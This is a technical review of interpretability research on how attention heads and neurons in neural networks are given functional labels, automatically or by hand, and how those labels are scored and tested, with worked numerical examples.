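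McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the head. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a predicted token's query matched that same token better than any other. For 84.70%, attending to a token put that token among the ten whose scores fell most. The researchers then deleted everything the head did except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

share explained = 1 − (error with only copy suppression kept) / (error with the head's direct effect removed).

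The "error" is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The result was 76.9%. Few labels have such strong support, because this test covers ordinary text instead of one type of sentence and also measures how much the label leaves out.

Successor heads map an item in a familiar sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) collected tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of all the tokens, its OV weights gave the next item a higher score than any other item in the sequence. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

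In Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, Gould and colleagues also applied a sparse autoencoder to the head's input and found ten features that roughly correspond to a number's last digit. "2", "32", "February" and "second" share one of these features. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head gave "eighth" the highest score. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53% for months. The edits did not work for days or letters, so the ten features cannot be the whole mechanism.

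Retrieval heads copy an answer out of a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short fact, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked about it. They counted a token as copied by a head if the model was generating that token and the head attended most strongly to the same token in the needle. The score is

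retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copied) / (all needle tokens),

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for the label.

The retrieval score uses only attention and the model's output, so it does not show that the head moved the token. Masking, which turns off chosen heads, gives better evidence. When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the needle was a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With its retrieval heads masked, the model still wrote fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

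The definition is still in use, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve long-context models through these heads. However, *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a head would get a low score if it found the right passage but the answer paraphrased it.

### Membership-testing heads

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, published in February 2026, Balogh describes heads in GPT-2 small that seem to test whether the current token has appeared before. Balogh compares them to Bloom filters, compact data structures that record which items a program has seen. A Bloom filter never misses a recorded item, but it sometimes reports an item it never recorded, and these errors become more common as it fills up.

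Balogh wrote 100 sets of three sentences. In one set, the first sentence repeats "doctor", the second repeats no content word, and the third replaces the second "doctor" with "physician". Four heads attended to true repeats at least 51 times as strongly as to a random earlier position after an unrepeated word. Some also responded to synonyms. Head 1.11 responded to them at 29% of its strength for a true repeat, and head 0.5 at 1%.

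One of the four, head 3.0, failed a later control. Balogh had first tested whether the heads fill up as the number of distinct tokens grows, but adding tokens also made the text longer. With the length fixed at 200 tokens, head 3.0 gave false alarms on every new token, even when the preceding text had only five distinct ones. Ordinary heads did the same, because they attend to earlier text whether or not the token has appeared before. Balogh therefore relabelled 3.0 as a general prefix-attention head.

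Of the three remaining heads, head 0.5 gave false alarms on at most 0.7% of new tokens and head 0.1 on at most 4%. For head 1.11, the rate rose from 62.7% with five distinct tokens to 100% with fifty. The Bloom filter formula fits head 1.11 almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the comparison to a Bloom filter specifically, because the fit has two adjustable parameters and only five data points, three of them at 100%. The formula doesn't fit the other two heads at all.

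Balogh acknowledges that these three heads were already known as duplicate-token heads. The study mainly adds a measurement of their errors and a comparison showing that they respond more broadly to repeated words than other duplicate-token heads do.

The new label for head 3.0 conflicts with its classification as a duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues ranked it among the top three duplicate-token heads on repeated random tokens, while Balogh ranks it 50th of 144. Both report using the same kind of test, and the disagreement is unresolved. Removing the head after the other two duplicate-token heads lowers the gap from 1.05 to 0.60, which is some evidence that it contributes to the task even if its duplicate-token label is wrong.

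It is also unclear how specialised the group is. When Balogh replaced the heads' output with its average, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeats and 13.0% on sentences without them. When Balogh set the output to zero instead, perplexity rose almost only on sentences with repeats. Balogh trusts the first method more, and its results suggest that the heads also do something unrelated to repetition.

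### Heads sorted by cognitive function

Other researchers start from abilities that psychologists recognise and look for the heads that support each one. *Cognitive Mirrors*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses eight functions: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. GPT-4o split questions from reasoning benchmarks into steps and labelled each step with one function. The human-checked dataset contains 570 questions and 3,402 steps.

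For each step, Ma and colleagues recorded the output of every head at the five most important tokens of the model's answer. They then trained a classifier to predict the step's function from these outputs, and ranked heads by how much they contributed to each prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 59 heads for mathematics and 139 for inference.

A classifier can only show that a head's output differs between kinds of question. A head that copies digits might rank as a mathematics head because answers to mathematical questions contain more digits. Masking is a stronger test because it shows whether the model's answers depend on the head. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking random heads left 85% of retrieval answers close to the originals, but masking the retrieval heads left only 8% close. On 100 school mathematics problems, masking the mathematics heads reduced the model's accuracy from 82% to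 38%.

Masking the heads identified for a function did not always impair it more than masking random heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the mathematics heads left 80% of mathematical answers intact, compared with 70% after random masking. In Qwen3-8B, masking the logic heads did no more damage to logic than masking random ones.

In a companion study, *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (December 2025), Jiang, Ma and colleagues extended the method to models that process both images and text. They used 1,409 questions broken into 5,744 steps and a revised list of eight functions, three of them visual. They trained a separate classifier for each head and function, and labelled the top 10% of heads for each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the inference heads reduced accuracy on inference steps to 1%, compared with 85% when random heads were masked.

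Results on outside benchmarks were much more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes a significant drop in all models. When Jiang and colleagues masked the mathematics heads, InternVL3-8B fell from 93% to 13% on a visual mathematics test, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B only fell from 70% to 59% and InternVL3-2B rose from 20% to 29%. Three of the six models scored 20% or less before masking, so their scores could not fall far. On a test of visual knowledge, masking the heads for recognising objects and scenes caused a large drop in only one model.

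### Sorting by operation and sorting by task

Researchers have named some attention heads after an operation such as matching, copying or suppressing ("induction", "copy suppression"), and others after a task a person would want done ("mathematics", "inference"). They have used "retrieval" both ways. Wu and colleagues define retrieval heads by a copying operation, while Ma and colleagues define them by a class of questions, so the heads they identify may not be the same.

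A label that names a head's operation lets researchers predict what the head will do with particular tokens, even in nonsensical text. It can also help them predict mistakes. The indirect-object circuit works by detecting repeated names, so if the correct answer is "Mary", a second "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra "John" instead, it was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, but the label "head for indirect objects" would not have suggested it.

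Engineers can use a head's task label to predict which abilities will suffer when the head is missing, and this can be enough for their purposes. Tan and colleagues didn't need to know how retrieval heads work to build a model that handles long texts efficiently. They kept full attention only in the heads most important for retrieval and gave the others a kind that needs less computation. With one full-attention head for every seven others, their model matched the overall performance of a model that mixes whole layers, with one full-attention layer for every three others.

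The two schemes divide heads differently because a task can need several operations, each of which can also serve other tasks. The indirect-object task, for example, uses matching, copying and suppression. Copying also helps with much more than answering questions about a document. When Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads, models got worse at problems they solved by writing out intermediate steps, but their performance hardly changed when they answered directly. This is because retrieval heads copy earlier text, and step-by-step reasoning has to keep referring back to the question and to earlier steps.

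Task labels are also hard to keep separate. Ma and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads affect knowledge recall, which should depend on stored facts instead of the prompt. Masking the retrieval heads left 33% of recall answers intact, slightly fewer than the 38% left after masking the recall heads. On another measure of similarity, masking the recall heads had a larger effect on recall. Masking the recall heads left 75% of retrieval answers intact. Perhaps recall questions also require copying from the prompt, in which case "retrieval" is too narrow a name for what the retrieval heads do.

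Heads that serve several functions are a problem for both schemes. Jiang and colleagues found that 18% of the labelled heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function, and Ma and colleagues list their assumption of one function per head as a limitation. But overlap between tasks is ambiguous, because a head used in several tasks might perform several operations or a single operation that those tasks share.

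Studying the operation a head performs can sometimes show that different labels describe the same job. Earlier researchers had found "negative name movers" in one task and "anti-induction heads" in another, and McDougall and colleagues explained both in GPT-2 small as copy suppression. In other cases, one head does several separate jobs. Gould and colleagues examined where Pythia-1.4B's successor head, 12.0, improved predictions on random passages of ordinary text. Only 38% of the improvement came from cases of succession. The head also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and favoured numbers larger than those already mentioned, and 29% of the improvement fitted none of these descriptions. "Successor head" is a correct label for 12.0, but it leaves out most of what the head contributes. A task label such as "mathematics" would be no better, since it wouldn't lead readers to expect the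 head to complete acronyms.

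## How does a component get its label?

Researchers worked out many of the labels described so far by hand, sometimes over months. Nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have also developed procedures that label a whole network with little human judgement. These procedures use different evidence, such as annotated photographs, text that strongly activates the component, or the network's weights, and they can give the same component different labels.

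### Choosing from a list of concepts

An early automatic method picks each label from a fixed list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images called Broden, with annotations that mark where each concept appears, in most cases pixel by pixel. The concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The method then treats each neuron in an image network as if its job were to mark one of these concepts:

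1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above that level.
4. Compare this area with the annotated area for every concept.

The score, known as intersection over union, is

overlap = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area),

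with the pixels added up over all relevant images. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, the annotations mark 1,500 as "lamp", and 500 pixels are in both areas. Then 2,000 pixels are in at least one area, and the overlap is 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.04, and they give it the highest-scoring label. This is a low bar. Two areas of equal size would pass if they shared about 8% of their pixels.

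Human raters then judged the labels for neurons that people had already interpreted in AlexNet, an early image network. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to a shortage of suitable colours and textures in Broden.

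A neuron that detects something not on the list gets a low score or the nearest available label. For instance, the method labelled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, so it cannot supply a label like "whiskers pointing left", which the OpenAI group preferred to "cat" for one neuron in InceptionV1. The method keeps only the best label, so it does not record any second meaning.

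Bau and colleagues also checked whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of one another, using a rotation that a later layer could undo without any loss of accuracy. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the original neurons matched human concepts much better than arbitrary directions did. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out that the method can find interpretable neurons only if training produces them.

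### Turning descriptions into tests

Researchers can avoid the limits of a list by looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most and describing them in their own words. Most hand-made labels begin this way. The method is slow and reveals little about weak activations, but a description that works for one neuron can be used to test all the others.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, inspected many neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred such tests. One checks whether a token is all in capitals, another whether it contains a digit. Each test divides the tokens into two groups and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation this accounts for:

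share explained = 1 − (average variance within the groups) / (variance over all tokens),

where the larger group counts for more in the average. Imagine a neuron with activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 on the five tokens of "her furry dog and cat". The variance over all tokens is 12.16. A test for animal names puts the 8 and the 6 in one group and the zeros in the other. The average variance within the groups is only 0.4, so the test explains 97% of the variation. A test for the word "dog" leaves the 6 among the zeros and explains 56%.

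These tests are fast and precise, but they only find what someone has thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues happened to notice a neuron that seemed to respond to a comma in the previous token. They then shifted their word tests by one token and found many more neurons of this kind. Tests for topics such as medicine were much harder to write, and many neurons with a clear subject stayed uncategorised.

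### Explain, simulate and score

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the describing to a language model. Their group at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps, with details as given by Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*:

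1. **Explain.** Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and pick the five with the neuron's highest activations. Show GPT-4 every token in them with its activation, and ask for a short description.
2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the description and some new text, without the real activations. GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

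If *r* is the real activation on a token, *p* the predicted one, and *r̄* and *p̄* their averages, then

score = Σ(*r* − *r̄*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √( Σ(*r* − *r̄*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² ).

Suppose GPT-4 had labelled the imaginary neuron above "dogs". For "her furry dog and cat", the simulator might predict 0, 2, 8, 0 and 0, with a weak guess at "furry" and nothing for "cat". The real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. The averages are 2.8 for the real values and 2 for the predictions, and the score is

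36 / √(60.8 × 48) ≈ 0.67.

With the label "pets", the simulator might predict 6 for "cat" as well, which would raise the score to 0.97. The score doesn't depend on the overall size of the predictions, so halving all of them wouldn't change it.

The real scores were mostly low. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. A score can be low because GPT-4 wrote a bad label, the simulator misread a good one, or the neuron has no short description. The score also depends on the text used. Neurons are seldom active, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. The OpenAI group therefore also scored labels on a mixture of random and strongly activating excerpts, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024).

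The same group tried changing the component instead of the label. A program repeatedly adjusted a direction in layer 10 to make GPT-4's predictions fit it better, then obtained a new label. On the mixed excerpts, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain is unsurprising because the program was maximising this score.

High scores are also hard to interpret because a language model makes the predictions. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a high score might come from a good label or from the simulator's own skill at finding patterns. The label also describes only what activates the neuron. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences, and its label would be the same in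 either case.

Labels also depend on how researchers present the evidence. Lee and colleagues replaced the long table of tokens and activations with ordinary text followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When GPT-3.5 labeled the same neurons using the new format, the labels' average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21, and human ratings rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. The change made no significant difference with GPT-4, the stronger model.

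The method spread because it scales well. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its version could label 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the highest-confidence labels for GPT-2 XL can fail stricter tests.

### Revising and splitting labels

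The 2023 procedure bases each label on a fixed set of excerpts, but a person who was unsure would look for new examples. MAIA, an image-network labeller that Atkinson and Feucht also describe, gives a language model tools for creating and editing images, so the model can propose a label, test it on new images and revise it based on the neuron's response. Such a system could generate a picture of a fur coat to check whether a neuron detects fur or dog bodies.

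A single label for a polysemantic neuron tends to be vague or incomplete. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give such a neuron a separate label for each meaning. A language model first lists everything that the neuron's strongly activating texts might have in common. It breaks this list into separate conditions, a clustering program groups similar conditions, and the model writes a label for each group. The model then revises each label several times, using the correlation between predicted and real activations as feedback.

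In the layers they tested, Liu and colleagues found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 2.3 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 but did not change the number of meanings, which the clustering had already fixed. Clustering by the similarity of descriptions may also separate things that the network treats alike. For the John neuron in Llama, it could easily produce one label about password cracking and another about the Gospels, although the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

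Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, split by strength of activation instead. Their method, NeuronLens, goes back to a fixed list of concepts, such as the four topics in a collection of news articles. For each concept, it computes the average activation μ and the standard deviation σ over the texts with that topic, and assigns the concept the range

μ − τσ to μ + τσ,

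where researchers choose τ. With an average of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and τ = 2, the range is 1 to 3. (Haider and colleagues call each number in a layer's output vector a neuron, so their items are positions in the residual stream and not MLP neurons.)

In one case from Llama-3.2-3B, typical activations for technology articles came from texts about microprocessors. Articles near the top of the range also covered business matters such as subscription plans, and some near the bottom mentioned sport or world news. Haider and colleagues tried to remove a concept by changing only the activations within its range. This damaged other concepts by up to 25 percentage points less than disabling the whole component did. The ranges still overlap. If a second concept had the range 2.5 to 4.5, an activation of 2.8 would fit both.

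### Labels from effects

Researchers can also ignore the inputs and label a component by what it adds to the residual stream. The quickest way is vocabulary projection, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores directly to the vector that a neuron or SAE feature adds, giving a score for every token in the vocabulary. The component most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no text. It leaves out the component's effects through later layers, so it is most informative near the end of the network.

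Amplification captures some of those indirect effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, held a component at a high activation while the model processed 32 short random texts, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. They compared labels from amplification, vocabulary projection and strongly activating text in two ways:

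- **Inputs.** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the component according to the label, and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation.
- **Outputs.** The model wrote text with the component amplified, and then with each of two random components amplified. The label passed if a judge model could use it to pick the right set of texts. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

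Labels did better on the test that matched the kind of evidence they were based on. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels from activating text passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for labels from vocabulary projection. On the output test, with SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, labels from vocabulary projection passed 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for labels from activating text. Labels that combined all three kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

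One feature shows why the combination helps. It activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Separately, these observations suggest the labels "business competition" and "war", but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Researchers can also amplify or suppress each neuron in turn while the model answers a fixed question, such as "Who are you?", and sort the neurons by the replies. This labels each neuron pole by the model's behaviour, which is easier to understand than a list of tokens. But the catalogue can include only effects that show up in answers to that question, so a neuron that affects only French verbs would probably appear to do nothing. Pushing a neuron far beyond its usual range may also produce effects that it never has in ordinary use.

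### Labels from the shape of the weights

The distribution of the numbers from vocabulary projection is informative even before anyone reads the tokens. One useful measure of its shape is kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that raised one token in every 100 and left the others alone would have a kurtosis of about 98, while one that raised half the vocabulary and lowered the other half by the same amount would have a kurtosis of 1.

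Gurnee and colleagues used measures such as kurtosis to find neurons by their effect on token scores. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small set of related tokens, such as years, and a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. Both kinds have effects with high kurtosis across the vocabulary. A partition neuron raises the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of another, for instance tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't.

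Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use kurtosis to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors, *w*, and looks for a nearby vector *v* with a high kurtosis across the vocabulary. A program adjusts *v* to minimise

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(*v*)) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*),

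where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first term favours vectors that affect a few tokens strongly. The rest keeps *v* close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance. After finding one vector, the program hides the tokens that stood out most and searches again, 50 times in all. Each result is called a vocabulary channel.

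Finding the channels requires no text, but labelling them does. A language model labels each channel using the channel's top 50 tokens and texts that align with it. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 58% to 71% of the channels passed a test like Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, compared with 41% to 49% of SAE features matched to the same neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, only about 47% of the channels passed, which was still better than the SAE features. The method assumes that a neuron's meanings correspond to sets of tokens, which is less likely in early layers.

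*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares what a neuron detects with what it adds. A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights, one of which controls the gate. The paper computes the cosine similarity between each of these and the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, and treats two vectors as unrelated if their similarity is between −0.5 and 0.5. This sorts the neurons into six classes. The counts below are for OLMo-7B, an open research model.

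| Class | What the neuron typically does | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Detects a direction and adds more of it | 260 | Raises "review" where it is already likely |
| Conditional enrichment | Does this only if the gate detects another direction | 122,347 | Raises "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | Detects a direction and subtracts it | 847 | Acts against "again", with exceptions |
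| Conditional depletion | Does this only if the gate detects another direction | 12,483 | Raises "these" where the stream points away from it |
| Proportional change | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on another one | 23,942 | Raises "when" if words about time are likely |
| Orthogonal output | Adds a direction unlike either one it detects | 192,377 | Raises "there" after "here or" |

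The calculation takes less than a minute per model and puts every neuron in a class. The class does not specify a neuron's subject, so 122,347 neurons share a label that could apply to neurons related to countries or to punctuation. Gerstner and Schütze chose examples that they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so other neurons may be harder to understand.

The geometry can also mislead, because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron's two input vectors can therefore look unrelated while both help to detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and found that it makes some "conditional" neurons behave much like unconditional ones.

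### From labels to families

Someone has to decide which components belong together to turn a list of labels into a taxonomy. Gurnee and colleagues grouped neurons by hand in two ways. Grouping them by what activates them gave families for particular words, letters, positions in the text, the previous token, grammar and topics. Grouping them by their weights gave families for prediction, suppression and partition, along with two rarer kinds. Entropy neurons make the model more or less confident without favouring particular tokens. Attention-deactivation neurons make an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which largely switches the head off.

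A neuron can get a very different label when the criterion changes. For example, some suppression neurons lower the scores of year tokens, but they activate far more often when the next token really is a year. Such a neuron would be classified as a detector of upcoming years based on its inputs, but as a suppressor of years based on its output.

Gerstner and Schütze also applied Gurnee and colleagues' output families to OLMo-7B, showing how little two taxonomies can have in common. Of the model's 352,256 neurons, 349,521 belonged to none of these families. Only 241 of the 122,347 neurons in conditional enrichment, the second-largest of the six input-output classes, had an output family. The sizes of the families also depend on where the thresholds are set. Gerstner and Schütze chose the threshold for partition neurons to give exactly 1,000 of them.

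Software can also do the grouping. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, the OpenAI group describes converting its GPT-2 XL labels into vectors that represent their meaning, clustering the vectors and asking GPT-4 to name each cluster. This quickly produces families for a whole model, but it groups neurons only by their labels. It puts two neurons with similar descriptions together even if their effects are opposite, and any mistake in a label carries over into the taxonomy.

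Some taxonomies don't sort components by subject. *Role Taxonomy of Units in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2023) sorts neurons into four types by their functional preference on the training data and, separately, on test data that the network has not seen. The proportions of the four types are closely related to how well a network handles new examples, so they could help someone judge whether it has merely memorised its training data. The types would not help anyone find the neurons for curves or years, which could be spread over all four.

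### Neuronpedia as a working catalogue

Neuronpedia brings many of these methods together. Its collections come from companies and individual researchers, and include Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. Most are sets of SAE features, but one is a set of MLP neurons. On a model's page, such as *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)*, visitors can look up a feature by its number, search the labels, or enter text to see which features it activates.

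An entry can have several labels, each listed with the method and language model that produced it. For example, Neuronpedia gives two labels for one feature in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "Second person", and a GPT model produced a longer label that covers references to the speaker or the listener. Only the longer label covers words like "I" and "my", so the two give different predictions for a sentence such as "I lost my keys", and at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

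Visitors to Neuronpedia can also request new labels, and some entries name the user who did so. Other entries have only a poor label. For neuron 2,771 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, GPT-4 Turbo's output reported no pattern and called the neuron "Neuron 4". The entry has no score for this label, but it has a button for generating another, with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 as the suggested model.

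The list of tokens a feature promotes doesn't always help in labelling it. According to Neuronpedia, the top tokens for one feature from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include "_logits", the Czech word "více" ("more") and the fragment "nutrit". These have nothing obvious in common, and the feature raises each one's logit by only 0.06 or 0.07. Most of the network comes after layer 11, so the feature's main effects may well be indirect, through later layers.

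Where labels do have scores, visitors can look up how they were calculated. For the score on the page Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, a language model sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the label fits them. In half the cases the highlighted tokens really activated the feature, say, and in the other half they are random. The score is

(share of real activations accepted + share of random highlights rejected) / 2.

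If the model accepts eight of ten real activations and rejects nine of ten random highlights, the label scores 0.85. A label broad enough to fit any text would score only 0.5, because the model would accept all the random highlights too.

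## How is a label tested?

A label is a hypothesis. Few labels have been tested as much as those of the curve detectors, for which there are seven kinds of evidence. The table lists the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Use the label to predict activations on new inputs | The label fits only the examples that suggested it | Whether the network uses the component |
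| Ablation | Remove the component's contribution | The behaviour does not depend on the component at all | What the component contributes |
| Activation patching | Replace the activation with its value from another input | The effect is only general damage from removing something | What the component does with information that both inputs share |
| Double dissociation | Ablate two components in turn and measure two abilities | One ability is simply easier to disrupt than the other | How each component produces its effect |

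The later tests do not replace the earlier ones, because a component can pass all three tests that change the network even if its label describes the wrong inputs.

### Prediction on new inputs

A label based on a neuron's strongest activations will usually fit them, so a fair test needs other inputs. Two numbers summarise the result:

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (all inputs that fit the label)

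recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (all inputs that activate the neuron).

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, because it includes the three animals that aren't pets. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. Neither measure is enough alone, because each gives a wrong label a perfect score.

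*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a wrong label that would nearly always get a perfect score from OpenAI's explain-and-simulate method. The neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five strongly activating excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

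1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005.

The mistake would therefore go unnoticed 99.5% of the time. A tester who wrote ten sentences with "2000" and ten with "2001" would find it, because the precision would be 10/20 = 0.5.

The same paper audits GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL in this way, using a sample of 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit the label. The auditors also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

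These were among the best labels in the collection, so the result is poor. Still, when the auditors paired labels with random neurons, the labels predicted essentially nothing, so GPT-4's labels contain real information. The audit also counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. But OpenAI's scores did not help to identify the better labels within this group. Their correlation with the audit's results was −0.1, although the narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, makes a correlation hard to detect.

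Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that covers pasta, so two testers could reach different results for the same neuron. The auditors suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language than in English.

### Scores that miss mistakes

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scoring formulas. They took neurons with suitable labels and altered each label in two ways. They made it too narrow by randomly removing half the inputs it covered, and too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many as before. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases. They required a drop of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for more than 90% of neurons.

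Only five of the 18 formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when a label became too broad. A very common test shows people a neuron's top images and asks whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so it doesn't detect labels that are too broad.

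Other formulas failed because most components are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and its label covers all of those tokens and equally many others. The label is wrong half the time it applies. But it accepts every real activation and correctly rejects 998 of every 999 inactive tokens, so the average of the two shares is

(1 + 998/999) / 2 ≈ 0.9995.

Neuronpedia's highlighted-token score is an average of this kind. In the experiments, such an average fell for only 54% of neurons when the label became too broad.

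Even a good formula can perform badly if the inputs are poorly chosen. Correlation detected over 99% of the broadened labels on an ordinary sample, but only 60% when half the sample consisted of the neuron's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's method. Oikarinen and colleagues then compared the formulas on neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 means that every correct label outscores every incorrect one, correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample. They regard these checks as a minimum. The checks apply only to labels that describe what activates a component.

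### The BERT illusion

A label can also do well on one collection of text and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer uses to summarise a sentence, and called each number a neuron. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

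To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how anyone had chosen them.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence for a general label. It is also no evidence that the neuron is a natural part of the network, because random directions produced patterns just as well. In AlexNet, random mixtures of neurons matched far fewer concepts than the neurons themselves, but that test used a fixed list of concepts, while the BERT annotators could name anything they noticed.

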